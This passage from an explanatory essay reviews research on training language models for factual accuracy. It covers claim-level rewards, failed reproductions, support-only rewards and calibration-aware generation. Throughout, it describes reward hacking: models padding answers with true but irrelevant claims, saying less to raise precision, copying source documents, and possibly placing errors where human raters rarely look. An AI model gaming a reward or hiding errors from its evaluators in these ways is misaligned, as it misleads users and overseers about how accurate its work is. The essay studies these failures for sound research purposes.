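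As a control, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. But the evaluators judged a single conclusion rather than having to find a few false claims among dozens of true ones.

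None of the three studies alone shows that models learn to place errors where raters don't look. Singhal and colleagues measured length, Lin and colleagues counted errors, and Wen and colleagues measured whether people detect a wrong conclusion. The detection rate can also fall without any errors moving. Suppose an answer has two errors that raters notice 65% of the time and two that they notice 5% of the time, for an average detection rate of 35%. If training removes one of the errors that are easier to notice and changes nothing else, the average falls to 25%, even though the answer is more accurate.

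To test whether training on ratings changes where errors appear, researchers would have to check every claim in long answers from before and after training. They would then compare how the error rate changed for the kinds of claims raters usually check and for the kinds they usually pass over. Finding more errors later in an answer wouldn't settle the question, because a model may have run out of facts it can state reliably.

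### Rewarding each claim

Developers can skip the overall rating and base the reward on claim-by-claim checks. The method of Chen and colleagues works like this:

1. The model writes four answers to the same prompt.
2. A program extracts the claims from each answer and checks them against web search results. The researchers cut the time for this from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds.
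3. A formula converts the counts into a reward.
4. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer higher than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of the detail term, and μ sets the weight of W.

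This changes the incentive considerably. With only the first term, adding a claim raises the expected reward if its chance of having support is greater than S / (T + 1). For the cholera answer, with 36 supported claims out of 40, that threshold is 88%, so the claim's chance of lacking support must be below 12%. Adding the second term with λ = 0.1 raises this limit to 21%. These limits assume the checker makes no mistakes. In practice, the incentive depends on the checker's detection rate instead of the rater's, and some checkers pass half or more of the unsupported claims.

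Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. A GPT-4o judge compared the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
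| Precision and a little detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, judge and a little detail (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| Precision, judge and more detail (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The third row has the highest precision and the lowest approval. The researchers found that the model had added general statements to these answers that were true but less relevant to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge's verdict to the reward mostly fixed this. Precision isn't enough to compare these models, because the answers in the last row contain six more unsupported claims than those in the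 fourth row at almost the same precision.

Precision rose by 23 points with the preferred version, but the evidence for a gain that large is weak. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, though with different underlying models, and no human checked the claims. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training at a tenth of its length, which is too short to refute the original result. In their run, precision in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9.

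Amatya and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with five published methods, including this one and FLAME, and compared the results on common tests. With two exceptions, no method clearly beat the untrained model. Chen and colleagues' method showed a small gain once irrelevant claims were removed, and another apparent gain was an artifact of one model's very short replies. Larger gains may still be possible, because the team used a small model, ran each method once and often trained for less time than the original researchers had.

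The researchers confirmed that the reward formula gives credit for true but irrelevant claims, and found such claims in 36% of the biographies produced by their version of the method. That figure doesn't show that the reward caused the irrelevant claims, because the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares, up to 46%.

### Saying less

A model can also raise its precision by leaving things out. When Chen and colleagues built pairs of answers for a simpler kind of training, they required the two answers to be within about 10% of each other in length. The more accurate answer in a pair is usually shorter, and without this rule the model would have learned to write much less.

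Training pushes a model hardest to say less when a single unsupported claim forfeits the whole reward. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 40 claims earns the reward 67% of the time, and one with 20 claims earns it 82% of the time. Adding a claim lowers the expected reward if there is any chance that the claim is unsupported.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained models with a reward of this kind. They also tried a checklist of points that a good answer to each question should cover, which GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model had drafted. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

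| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 46% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and a judge's preference | 27% | 50% | 24.9 |

With the support-only reward, the model produced far more answers with no unsupported sentences, partly by covering less of what the question asked for. In a second model, factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6 per answer and coverage fell from 36% to 16%. The combined reward avoided this loss of coverage but gave up much of the gain in support. It also made answers longer, so the number of errors per answer could have risen. Wang and colleagues don't report how many unsupported sentences there were in the 73% of answers that had at least one.

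Other recent rewards use different safeguards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward only if every claim is supported, but also applies a penalty based on information density. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a preference reward and a penalty for excessive length. When the reward depends on agreement with supplied documents, a model can also score well by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that common defenses against this only lead models to exploit the reward in other ways.

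Lin and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by combining ordinary preferences with preferences for factual precision, and by fine-tuning on the model's own answers to factual prompts. Their model made 28.5 unsupported claims per biography, compared with 35.0 for a model trained on ordinary preferences alone, and slightly more supported claims (25.9, compared with 24.6). A judge preferred each model's answers about equally often. Amatya and colleagues reproduced the method's accuracy in biographies but not its helpfulness. Their version won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 51.2%.

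### Teaching a model to leave out its doubts

In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* introduced *calibration-aware generation*, which trains a model to judge its own claims before it answers. VeriScore checks each step of the model's reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer, so it can later work without a checker. Smaller models get further training from a larger one.

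The researchers compared this with a reward like Chen and colleagues'. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over five sets of prompts:

| Model | Original | Claim-level reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% / 75.0% | 55.5% / 73.4% | 65.0% / 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% / 79.4% | 60.3% / 78.0% | 69.7% / 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% / 79.9% | 64.9% / 81.1% | 72.5% / 78.8% |
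| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4% / 63.2% | 54.4% / 73.5% | 64.1% / 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% / 67.7% | 63.0% / 80.6% | 70.4% / 79.0% |

Calibration-aware generation raised precision by about 8 to 10 points in every model. The claim-level reward barely changed precision, even in Llama 3.1 8B, where Chen and colleagues had reported a 23-point gain. Together with Amatya and colleagues' result, this makes the original gain look hard to reproduce, although researchers have less reason to tune a rival method carefully than their own.

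The Qwen models' answers became 56–63% shorter, but their recall fell only slightly. Recall stops rising once an answer reaches the target number of supported claims, so an answer that drops from twice the target to exactly the target loses half its supported claims without losing any recall. Some of the missing text was presumably unsupported or repetitive, but the published scores don't show how much useful detail was also lost.

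The paper also derives a rule for when to include a statement. If a true statement adds u to the score and a false one subtracts v, the model should include a statement when the probability that it is true is at least v / (u + v). If v is nine times u, the model should be at least 90% sure. In the experiments, a threshold of 40–50% worked best, which corresponds to v being no larger than u. That suits a score that combines precision and recall, but a developer of a medical chatbot might choose a higher threshold and accept shorter answers.

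### What falling error rates show

OpenAI has found that newer models make fewer errors, which someone could cite as evidence that approval doesn't reward false detail. Because OpenAI's graders check individual claims, the drop can't come entirely from errors becoming harder for human raters to notice.

This is strong evidence that developers can outweigh the incentive, and it rules out the idea that training on approval must make models less accurate overall. It doesn't show that the incentive is gone, because web search, greater knowledge, better rewards and more willingness to leave out doubtful facts could each have lowered error rates while ratings still favored extra detail. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the ratings and check the claims in both sets of answers.

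The formula also predicts that more accurate models will write more. At an error rate of 1%, adding an average claim raises the expected rating even if the rater notices every error. GPT-5.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.4 and made more claims, which fits the prediction, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether ratings caused the increase.

An average error rate of 1% can also obscure the claims that matter most here, which have a 10–50% chance of being false. For example, GPT-5 Thinking made few errors in biographies but many on SimpleQA, so there were still many doubtful facts it could have included. Falling error rates don't measure how noticeable the remaining errors are. A model could make half as many errors as its predecessor while readers find a smaller share of them, and only a test with human readers would detect that change.
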